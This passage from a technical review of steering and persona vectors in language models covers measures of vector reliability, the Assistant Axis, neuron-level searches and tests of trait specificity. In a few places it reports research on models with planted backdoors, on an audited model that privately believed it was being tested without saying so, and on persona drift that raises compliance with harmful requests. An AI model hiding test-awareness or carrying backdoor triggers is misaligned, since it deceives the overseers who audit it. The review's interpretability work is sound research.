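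In the earlier example with two-entry activations, the exaggerated answers were at (3, 1) and (5, 1), the measured ones were at (1, 1) and (1, 3), and the hyperbole vector was (3, −1). Pairing the answers in that order gives differences of (2, 0) and (4, −2). Their cosine similarities with the vector are 0.95 and 0.99, so the directional agreement is 0.97. Swapping the two measured answers leaves the vector unchanged but lowers the agreement to 0.92. The measure therefore makes most sense when both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

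The mixed sycophancy vector scores lower. The three flattery differences each have a similarity of 0.83 with it and the two giving-in differences 0.55, for an average of 0.72. Random scatter around a single direction could give the same average. Braun's thesis defines a second measure that can distinguish the two cases, the similarity between each pair of differences. In the mixture, every pair has a similarity of either 1 or 0, which reveals two groups, while scatter would give a range of values without that gap.

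Braun and colleagues ranked the 36 behaviours by how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose as the coefficient increased from −1.5 to 1.5. The six most steerable behaviours had high directional agreement. In the six least steerable, the differences were much more dispersed, and some were perpendicular to the vector. Across all 36, behaviours with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

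Braun also compares the lengths of the differences with the length of the vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a shorter vector. For the most steerable behaviours, an individual difference was typically about twice as long as the vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would imply average similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even the most steerable behaviours were far from the near-perfect agreement in the two-dimensional example.

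### Measuring whether the two sets separate

The second measure, separability, concerns how much the two sets overlap along the vector. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated the discriminability index:

*d*′ = |*m*⁺ − *m*⁻| / √((*s*⁺² + *s*⁻²) / 2)

Here *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ are the average projections of the two sets, and *s*⁺² and *s*⁻² are their variances, which measure how widely each set's projections spread. A high *d*′ means the averages are far apart compared with the spread within each set.

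In the hyperbole example, the averages are 3.16 apart and the variances are 0.9 and 0.1, so *d*′ is about 4.5. If the averages stayed the same but both variances were 10, *d*′ would fall to 1. If the distributions were also bell-shaped, a randomly chosen measured answer would have a higher projection than a randomly chosen exaggerated one about 24% of the time. Adding the vector to an activation would still move it the same distance, but position along the line would no longer distinguish the two kinds of answer well.

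The two clusters were clearly separate for the most steerable behaviours in the study and overlapped for the least steerable. Higher *d*′ also predicted larger effects and fewer failures. Because *d*′ takes spread into account, it may capture something missed by the simpler measure Bas and Novak used when they found no effect.

The thesis checks whether another line would separate the sets better. It uses logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the line with the most separation relative to the spread within each set. Both methods found lines along which the sets overlapped little or not at all, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model had a good direction that the subtraction missed, because Braun plotted the same activations used to fit each line. With only 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, a near-perfect fit is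 likely whatever the labels, as in Frising and Balcells' regression. Showing that the separation is real would require testing the lines on new questions.

Directional agreement and *d*′ use only the activations that went into the vector, so a researcher can calculate them before steering and use them to decide which traits need a closer look.

### Examples that move the wrong way

A vector can produce an average gain even if it fails on many questions. Braun and colleagues counted anti-steerable examples, the questions on which adding the vector made the model less inclined to choose the target answer. They measured this inclination as the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities.

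One of their datasets tests a preference for immediate rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the target answer is to take the 10 dollars. Suppose the difference is −3 without steering and −3.4 with it. The example counts as anti-steerable, although the model prefers to wait in both cases. A fall from 5 to 4 also counts, although the model still prefers the target answer. The measure therefore records the direction of the change, not whether the model's choice changed.

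The researchers built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions with a coefficient of 1. The ranges below reflect the seven prompt formats.

| Behaviours | Examples that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | About half |

For single behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector with no consistent effect would move about half of the examples each way by chance, so a share near 50% means that the vector didn't reliably steer the behaviour. In the least steerable group, some formats lowered the model's average preference for the target answer.

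These figures come from choices between two fixed answers. For hyperbole in free text, a researcher could compare the judge's scores for each question with and without steering. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a small drop in score on one question could be chance. The researcher would need several answers to each question in both conditions before calling a question anti-steerable.

### What disagreement can and can't diagnose

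A vague target is only one possible cause of low agreement. Braun prefers the explanation that the model represents some behaviours in a way that no single direction can approximate. The direction for giving in, for instance, might depend on whether the subject is geography or medicine. Even a very precise description would then lead to scattered differences.

The multiple-choice format can also add disagreement. The target is answer A in some pairs and answer B in others, so the part of the difference that comes from the letter points in opposite directions. The choice of layer might matter as well, since these tests used only layer 13. Too little data is a less likely cause. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500, although the 500 included those 150. A vector that changes little as pairs are added can still be an average of two different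 behaviours.

Braun's evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that unreliability is mainly a property of how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. All seven formats used the same questions and the same idea of each behaviour, so if a dataset mixed two behaviours, every format would have mixed them too. The experiments didn't compare loose definitions with sharper ones, so they didn't test the effect of vagueness.

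They also started from existing question sets rather than written trait descriptions, and the instructions came later. The thesis and the paper use the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same 36 datasets, so the thesis extends the paper but doesn't replicate it independently. The thesis presents its findings as correlations and acknowledges that a coherent representation in the model might explain both the agreement and the successful steering.

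High agreement can also be misleading, which matters particularly for persona vectors. When Braun added written instructions, the differences agreed much more closely. With some formats that used instructions, vectors from only ten pairs were more than 0.95 similar to the full vector for most behaviours, yet they steered no better.

A likely reason is that all the positive prompts shared one instruction and all the negative prompts shared another, so the same difference between instructions appeared in every pair, regardless of the question. Persona vectors also reuse a handful of instructions across many questions, so their differences could agree closely even if the instructions didn't describe a coherent trait. Comparing the vectors from separate pairs of instructions is a better check, because differences in how those instructions describe the trait remain in the comparison.

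### Behaviours that nobody has named

The procedure can't begin without a name or description of the trait, because one model uses it to write prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and the judge uses it to score the responses. In an invented example, a model gives more timid advice whenever users mention their age. A researcher could build vectors for a thousand traits without ever comparing prompts that mention age with prompts that don't. A vector for caution might respond to the timid answers, but it wouldn't show that mentioning age triggers them. Once somebody notices the pattern, a one-sentence description is enough to test for it.

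Noticing a behaviour that no one has described is a separate task, and researchers have tried at least two ways to make it easier. One is to collect enough named characters that the space between them becomes informative. Another is to examine the parts of the model without choosing a trait in advance.

### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* takes the first approach. Its researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from gamer and editor to oracle and hive. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models that are larger than most in this field. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. After filtering and averaging, the researchers had 377 to 463 role vectors per model, which is more than the number of roles because some roles produced two.

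Next they used principal component analysis to find the main ways the role vectors differed. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variation. In all three models, the first component had characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on this component were very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The later components were harder to interpret and matched less well across models. Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the third component in the other two models.

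On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' ordinary answers, with no role to play, were 0.03 from one end of the first component. They were much nearer the middle on each of the next nine components. The first component therefore seemed to measure how closely a character resembles the default assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average vector for fully played roles. At the middle layer, this direction had a similarity above 0.71 to the first component in every model.

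Repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles produced a similar main component, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

The researchers found the direction for resemblance to the default assistant in the map and named it afterwards. Nobody had written a description of it and built contrasting prompts from that description. Steering along it also produced behaviour that the instructions hadn't requested. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that a laboratory in China had developed it. With some steering away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often invented nonhuman identities, and Llama invented human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. The researchers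 added "mystical" to their judge's categories because they had seen this.

Even this discovery drew on the list, which already contained prophets, bards and oracles. A map of this kind can reveal combinations and broad patterns among the roles used to build it, but it may miss a habit unrelated to any of them. On ordinary chat answers, the role components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The researchers, who call the list "likely incomplete", think the rest mostly reflects content and syntax. It could also include habits that no role on the list brought out.

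### Using the axis to notice drift

A projection onto the Assistant Axis can show that a model has left its usual character even if nobody knows which character it has adopted. The researchers tested this with simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject with each model, and repeated the experiment with three different frontier models playing the user.

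The models stayed close to their usual range in conversations about coding and writing but drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept them near the assistant end. They moved away from it when users disclosed painful feelings, pressed them to reflect on their own nature or asked for a particular literary voice.

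The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. So the models' position seems to depend largely on the current message rather than on a gradual drift that continues by itself, although each message also reflects the conversation before it.

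The researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it tended to comply with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, and the model complied often only as the demon. The projection is therefore most useful for finding unusual replies, which someone still has to read to find out what the model is doing.

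The researchers also used the axis to limit drift, with a method they call activation capping:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, rescaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the method adds 1.5 times *v* to the activation. If the projection is 3, it leaves the activation unchanged. The method was applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Unlike steering against a persona vector, it doesn't require a description of each harmful persona.

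The alarm will sometimes go off for harmless behaviour. "Dramatic" is among the traits furthest from the assistant in Qwen, so a user who asks for hyperbole might trigger it. The alarm could also miss the model that becomes timid when users mention their age, because timid advice may look much like a careful assistant's. The conversations were also simulated, and the researchers warn that real users may behave differently.

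### Looking at neurons without a trait in mind

The second approach starts with the model's neurons, the individual units inside its multi-layer perceptrons. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it works much like a small steering vector that certain contexts switch on. A model contains hundreds of thousands of these vectors or more, and a researcher can examine them without building a contrast.

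Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that it helps to look at what a neuron adds, not only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026), likewise argues that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will be active.

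The *Neuron Persona Library* describes a search that doesn't use a trait contrast. It pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Nobody had to list those identities beforehand, but the question limits what the search can find. A neuron that promotes exaggeration might do little to a one-line introduction, and one that makes advice timid would probably have no effect on it. Finding either would require another sweep with different questions.

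Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, come closer to a method for finding unknown behaviours. They compare each neuron in a model that has had further training with the same neuron in the original version. They tried this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours without a prior description of them.

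The comparison requires access to both versions of the model. It can only point to things the later training changed, so a habit already in the original version would not stand out. Some of Shone and Dunlap's other results start from a named target. The neurons they picked to detect harmful text generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their chosen neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for, so these results provide little evidence about unnamed behaviours.

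It is also uncertain how much a list of neuron meanings would reveal. Nick Cammarata, one of the Goodfire researchers, estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a model this way, because a neuron may act differently when others are active too. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, since the model in the *Neuron Persona Library* has about 98 billion possible pairs of neurons and far more groups of three. A broad style such as hyperbole may well depend on many neurons that look unremarkable individually.

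### From activations back to descriptions

Another way to find a name is to turn activations into text, the reverse of the usual order. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it needs no list of traits or labelled examples.

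During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers needed to support their findings with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a person.

A researcher who finds a recurring phrase in such descriptions can use it as the starting point for a persona vector, then test whether steering produces the behaviour. The phrase will still need careful editing. If it is "wants to please the user", for example, the researcher has to work out whether that means flattery, giving up correct answers or something else before writing any instructions.

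## Whether the direction is specific to the trait it is named after

Even an exact description can produce a vector for something broader than the trait. Suppose a researcher records a model's activations under the instruction "Exaggerate in every answer" and subtracts its activations under a neutral instruction to answer the question. The two conditions differ in exaggeration, but also in whether the model is adopting a special style at all. An instruction to be sarcastic would also produce this second difference. If the difference in style makes up most of each vector, a "hyperbole" vector and a "sarcasm" vector will have much the same effect.

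The usual checks would not show whether the direction is specific to hyperbole. Even if it represented a broader change, steering with it would raise the hyperbole score above its baseline. A random vector of the same length probably would not, because it does not represent a request to write in any particular manner. Reliability checks don't help either. Braun and colleagues found that vectors steer better when the activation differences behind them agree, but those differences could agree perfectly on the broader change.

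Xu and Sun propose another comparison, the competing-target test, which they tried on two theories of ethics. The researcher builds a second vector in the same way for a rival target, then checks whether the first vector produces the original target any better than the second does.

### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

A vector for Kantian ethics should produce Kantian reasons, not just more moral reasoning of any kind. A Kantian asks whether the rule behind an act is one that everyone could follow, while an act utilitarian asks how much good the act does for everyone affected. Both may tell someone not to deceive a friend. The Kantian objects that deception treats the friend merely as a means, while the utilitarian objects that the lie would reduce overall welfare.

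Xu and Sun used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They took their dilemmas from two public benchmarks and set aside 64 for building the vectors. They gave each model these 64 dilemmas with a neutral instruction, which asked only for a decision and brief reasons, and with an instruction that named and defined one of the frameworks. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token, averaged the differences between the two conditions and rescaled the result to length 1. They also built vectors with principal component analysis and with a classifier, and steered with coefficients of 1.5 and 3.

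This method contrasts the trait with a neutral instruction, where the usual persona-vector procedure uses an opposed one, and it takes activations from the prompt instead of the answers.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Merely mentioning Kant earned no points. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.

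The measure of specificity compares the two vectors on the same score:

specificity = ½ [(*K* with *v*ₖ − *K* with *v*ᵤ) + (*U* with *v*ᵤ − *U* with *v*ₖ)]

Here *K* and *U* are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and *v*ₖ and *v*ᵤ are the two vectors. Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.40 to 0.60, and the utilitarian vector raises the same score from 0.40 to 0.58. Then only 0.02 of the Kantian vector's 0.20 gain depends on which framework the vector was for.

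Averaging over both frameworks prevents a vector's greater strength from being mistaken for specificity. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian one raised both by 0.1, the Kantian half of the formula would give 0.1 and the utilitarian half −0.1. The average would be 0, which is correct because neither vector favours its own framework.

Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point rubric. They then used an equivalence test, which counts a vector pair as below this threshold only if the upper end of the plausible range for its specificity is below it. With an ordinary test, they might have found no significant difference just because they had used too few dilemmas.

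### What the test found

The main test used eight dilemmas that had played no part in building or tuning the vectors. The prompting column below shows the same formula applied to written instructions instead of vectors.

| Model | Prompting with a defined framework | Highest upper bound for any steering setting | Identical answers from the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.80 | 0.05 | 5% |
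| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Qwen | 0.98 | 0.02 | 31% |

Instructions separated the frameworks almost completely, raising one score and lowering the other, while the vectors moved both scores alike. In each model, specificity was below 1/12 in all six settings (three ways of building the vector, two coefficients). Xu and Sun repeated the test on another 24 dilemmas, using the mean-difference vectors with a coefficient of 3. Across all 32 dilemmas, specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

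The last column uses the same vectors and coefficient but needs no judge, because it is based on whether the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce the same answer word for word. When they do, no scoring method can find a difference between them. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed it in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed it.

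One dilemma concerns a teacher who suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer was to follow the policy, and it scored 0.83 for both frameworks. With the Kantian instruction, OLMo produced the argument that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal law, and the scores became 1.00 for the Kantian framework and 0.00 for the other. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83 and changed only a few phrases near the end of the answer.

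That example also shows that gentle steering was a weakness of the main experiment. The largest coefficient moved the activation only a sixth to a half of the distance from the neutral average to the framework average. On the eight dilemmas, no setting raised its own framework's score by the amount Xu and Sun required of a useful vector. A vector that hardly steers can't be very specific, but the three vectors that passed Xu and Sun's usefulness rule on four earlier dilemmas also had almost no specificity.

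### Optimistic and pessimistic tones

A negative result for the frameworks would mean little if the test could never give a positive one, so Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, again by subtracting the activations under a neutral instruction. The next table compares the two kinds of vector at twice the full length of the mean difference, a much stronger push than in the main experiment.

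| Model | Specificity of framework vectors | Specificity of tone vectors | Prompting for a tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| OLMo | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Qwen | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Each tone vector moved the answers towards its own tone. The pair scored well above 1/12 in all three models, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave similar figures (0.27, 0.18 and 0.23). So a vector built against a neutral instruction can be specific to its target, although it separates the tones much less clearly than an instruction does.

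The framework vectors did worse than the tone vectors in every model, but the evidence that the framework vectors are interchangeable is weaker at this strength. In Llama and Qwen, the plausible range extends above the 1/12 margin, so the test is inconclusive. OLMo's 0.14 exceeds the margin, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector more so, and at least one of them damaged the answers more than the researchers allowed.

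Hyperbole seems closer to a tone than to an ethical theory, which gives some reason to expect a fairly specific vector. Nobody has run the test on it. The rival trait would need to be chosen carefully, because hyperbole and enthusiasm can occur together, unlike optimism and pessimism. A vector's failure to separate hyperbole from enthusiasm would count against it only if the written instructions could produce each without the other.

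### The shared part and the specific part

The difference between the frameworks and the tones shows up in the vectors themselves. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them. For the frameworks, let

*s* = (*v*ₖ + *v*ᵤ) / 2 and *d* = (*v*ₖ − *v*ᵤ) / 2

Then *v*ₖ = *s* + *d* and *v*ᵤ = *s* − *d*. Both vectors contain *s* and differ only in the sign of *d*.

How large *d* is depends on the angle between the vectors. Suppose both have length *r* and their cosine similarity is *c*. The squared length of *v*ₖ − *v*ᵤ is *r*² + *r*² − 2*r*²*c*, or 2*r*²(1 − *c*). Halving the vector divides its squared length by four, so the squared length of *d* is *r*²(1 − *c*)/2. As a fraction of the original length, the specific part is therefore

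length of *d* / *r* = √((1 − *c*) / 2)

If two unit vectors have a similarity of 0.875, the specific part of each has length √0.0625, or 0.25. It makes up about 6% of the vector's squared length, and the shared part makes up the other 94%. For example, the vectors (0.968, 0.25) and (0.968, −0.25) have this similarity and differ only in the sign of the second entry.

Xu and Sun's framework vectors had similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, so the part specific to each vector made up only 5% to 8% of the squared length. The tone vectors had similarities of 0.2 to 0.5, so by the same formula their specific part made up about 25% to 40%, assuming the vectors were roughly equal in length.

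To identify what the frameworks shared, Xu and Sun recorded activations under several other instructions. The shared part aligned well with the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, and less well with the effect of an irrelevant paragraph of the same length as the framework definitions. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective produced a shared part with a similarity of about 0.7 to this one, so the frameworks' shared part isn't purely ethical. It seems best described as a request to reason within some framework.

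These vectors were also very reproducible. Mean-difference vectors built from different samples of dilemmas had a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99, and principal component analysis gave nearly the same direction as averaging. A researcher who checked only stability would have missed that the vector was mostly not about Kant.

Persona vectors may have less in common with one another. Opposed instructions both ask for a manner, so the effect of simply being asked for one should largely cancel in the subtraction. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of 171 trait pairs, even the group with the most similar vectors had an average similarity of only 0.24, which would leave about 38% of the squared length as specific. But some pairs could be much more similar than the average, and the subtraction doesn't remove everything the vectors share. For example, exaggeration and sarcasm both take a model away from its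 usual manner, while their opposites keep it near. *The Assistant Axis* found that its 240 traits differed mainly in how close they were to the default assistant.

### Steering along the specific part alone

If the shared part causes the problem, the obvious fix is to remove it and steer with *d*. This amounts to subtracting the utilitarian activations directly from the Kantian ones, much as the persona-vector procedure does with opposed instructions.

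At its original length, *d* recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved. A random direction as long as the full framework vectors recovered as much, because disturbances of that size happened to lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Larger multiples of *d* recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect without damaging the answers too much, while a random direction of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times its original length, *d* recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen but damaged their answers too much, and every answer from OLMo ran to the token limit.

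The second judge gave less favourable scores, and in some of the comparisons where the two judges disagreed, it put the effect of steering towards the Kantian side along *d* at or below zero. The remedy therefore looks promising, but its measured effect depends on which judge is used.

Steering with the shared part *s* alone moved answers towards the Kantian side in all three models, though the effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction only in OLMo. This may be because a model told to apply some framework invokes rules more readily than welfare.

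Xu and Sun tested whether *d* was weak because it averaged over many dilemmas. They computed a separate vector for each dilemma from the model's activations on that dilemma under the two instructions, but these vectors did no better. They also replaced the final prompt token's activation at every layer with the one it would have had under a framework instruction. The model then predicted the same first token as it would have with the instruction, but over the whole answer the replacement produced at most a tenth of the instruction's effect.

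Attention heads can attend to the words of an instruction in the prompt while the model generates each later token. A change at the end of the prompt can't provide this access. The weak results for *d* are therefore compatible with the model having a good representation of Kantian ethics that is spread across the instruction's tokens.

Layer 20 may not have been the best layer to steer, but tests at layers 12 and 26 gave much the same result, except at layer 26 in Llama, where specificity reached 0.09. The layers tested on either side of that one did not reach the margin.

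The scores are the least reliable part of the study. The two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 and their utilitarian scores at 0.43 to 0.68, and no people scored the answers. The judges did agree on which instructions and mean-difference vectors passed the test, so the overall contrast between prompting and steering is more reliable than any single score. However, that contrast was tested on only two frameworks and 32 dilemmas in three fairly small models.

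### Different vectors with the same effect

The competing-target test concerns two vectors with different names and similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* raises a related problem for a single trait. Even if the hyperbole vector works and has no unwanted effects on other traits, this may not show that it is the model's direction for hyperbole, because many other vectors could have worked equally well.

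The argument treats the rest of the model as approximately linear for small changes. A table of numbers called the Jacobian, *J*, then gives the change in each output logit for a small change in each entry of the activation. Steering with α*v* changes the logits by about α*Jv*. If some vector *n* has no effect on the logits, so that *Jn* = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*

Adding any multiple of *n* to *v* does not change the effect of *v*. The vectors with no effect make up the null space of *J*.

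A small example has three activation entries and two logits.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "catastrophe" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit for "inconvenience" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding (2, 0, 0) raises the logit for "catastrophe" by 2 and does not change the logit for "inconvenience". Adding (0, −2, 2) has the same result, because the effects of its two nonzero components on "inconvenience" cancel. The two vectors are perpendicular, but nobody could tell from the logits which one was added, because their difference, (2, 2, −2), lies in the null space.

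The two vectors would give different readings, though. An activation of (0, 0, 3) projects to 0 on the first vector and about 2.1 on the second. A vector that steers successfully may therefore still be unsuitable for detecting the trait.

The paper's proposition is that a steering vector can't be identified from its effects, because infinitely many vectors in other directions have the same effects. It lists three assumptions: the model's computation is smooth enough for a linear approximation, the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and steering can change the output at all. These assumptions are mild, but the proof also needs a null space that contains more than the zero vector, which is harder to guarantee.

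In the example, such a null space must exist because there are three entries and only two logits. A real model has more logits than entries, perhaps 50,000 to 4,000, so every direction might have at least a small effect. The paper argues that the null space is large in practice, which makes the result approximate. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, but the proof treats the null space as fixed when extending the result to all prompts. A vector that has no effect on an answer about umbrellas might therefore still affect one about libraries.

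### How good the experimental evidence is

The researchers tested vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random perpendicular direction to each vector and measured the change in trait scores as an effect size (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores). They counted effect sizes below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random directions for each trait, the effect size averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

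A second experiment compared mean-difference vectors with principal components for the same traits. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the effect sizes were all below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions gave nearly the same scores. This would be striking if both vectors steered well, but it would also happen if neither had much effect. The comparison can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include how far each vector moved the score from its unsteered level.

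Some of the other results are less favourable. With 50 random directions for each trait, the average effect size was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test with different kinds of prompts, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. The paper attributes this to noisy trait classifiers, but these vectors weren't equivalent by its own threshold.

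The logits give a more direct test, because adding a vector in the null space should leave them unchanged. The added directions changed the logits a great deal, even when the trait score didn't change. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.73 from their original values, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.93. For truthfulness, adding the perpendicular vector moved them further than steering had.

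The paper points out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one to it. In Qwen, adding caused 67% to 73% as much change as replacing. But for vectors of equal length, replacing one with a nearly perpendicular one moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular one, so we would expect a ratio of about 71% if every direction affected the logits equally. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 47% to 68%, and do suggest that some directions affect the logits less than others.

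The estimate of the null space's size has a similar problem. The researchers looked at how activations varied over 200 prompts and found between 57 and 139 substantial dimensions, out of thousands. If each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could not have shown more than 200 dimensions in any model. Pushing activations along directions in which they rarely vary may also still affect the output, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between variation and effect on the output.

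Many vectors can give similar scores for a trait, so a good score doesn't single out one of them. The averaged vector itself is still unambiguous, because the same activations always give the same mean difference and the researcher knows exactly which answers went into it. It is uncertain which parts of that vector change the model's behaviour, and whether the model uses the same direction when it exaggerates without being steered.

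In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. The test used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. A vector for legal terminology, for example, should contain the feature for legal terminology. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the right feature was among the vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time.

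That is a very poor match, but it may be partly due to the sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct ordinary activations, whereas a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. Most of the concepts also came from AxBench, where mean-difference vectors have performed badly even at steering.

### One vector with four effects

The matrix example assumed that doubling a push doubles its effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives evidence against relying on this assumption. He trained a single steering vector that steers for only one task at each of four coefficients, with a different task each time. One of the four tasks is negative sentiment.

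Hewitt's vector produces four different features depending on its coefficient, whereas a larger coefficient is usually expected to give more of the same feature. This is possible because later layers don't have to respond steadily as their input grows. Some of their units may respond only once a value passes a threshold, and others may cancel their effect as the value rises further.

In his second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. If adding vectors always combined their features, the sum should have produced the first two tasks together.

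Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector's entries until it has the wanted effect. One could object that an optimiser can find strange vectors that reveal little about ordinary ones. Hewitt replies that he sees no good reason to call a mean difference more natural, since averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" in a way that rules out his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

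The reply is fair about the meaning of "natural", but the two kinds of vector still come from different searches. Hewitt looked for a vector with four separate effects, which nobody does when averaging exaggerated answers. His result shows that nothing about models in general prevents the hyperbole vector from turning into something else at a coefficient of 3, but it doesn't show that this would happen. Hewitt also says that his examples don't rule out some directions being truly linear.

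For averaged vectors, researchers have to settle the question by reading the answers at each coefficient. Bas and Novak's trait scores rose and then fell as the coefficient grew, which shows that the effect isn't proportional. Text breaking down is a simpler explanation for the fall than a change of task, but a researcher who scored only hyperbole would see a fall in either case and couldn't tell which had caused it.

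Hewitt's result also limits the non-identifiability argument. That argument applies only while the linear approximation holds, so two vectors that are indistinguishable at a small coefficient may have quite different effects at a larger one. Testing a range of coefficients could rule out some of the alternatives.

### Control without a pure direction

This may not matter to someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour. The non-identifiability paper itself calls the limitation "representational, not functional". A shop that wants exaggerated advertisements for umbrellas needs a vector that reliably produces them in readable prose. The shop need not care whether a hundred other vectors would do the same, or whether this one also adds some enthusiasm.

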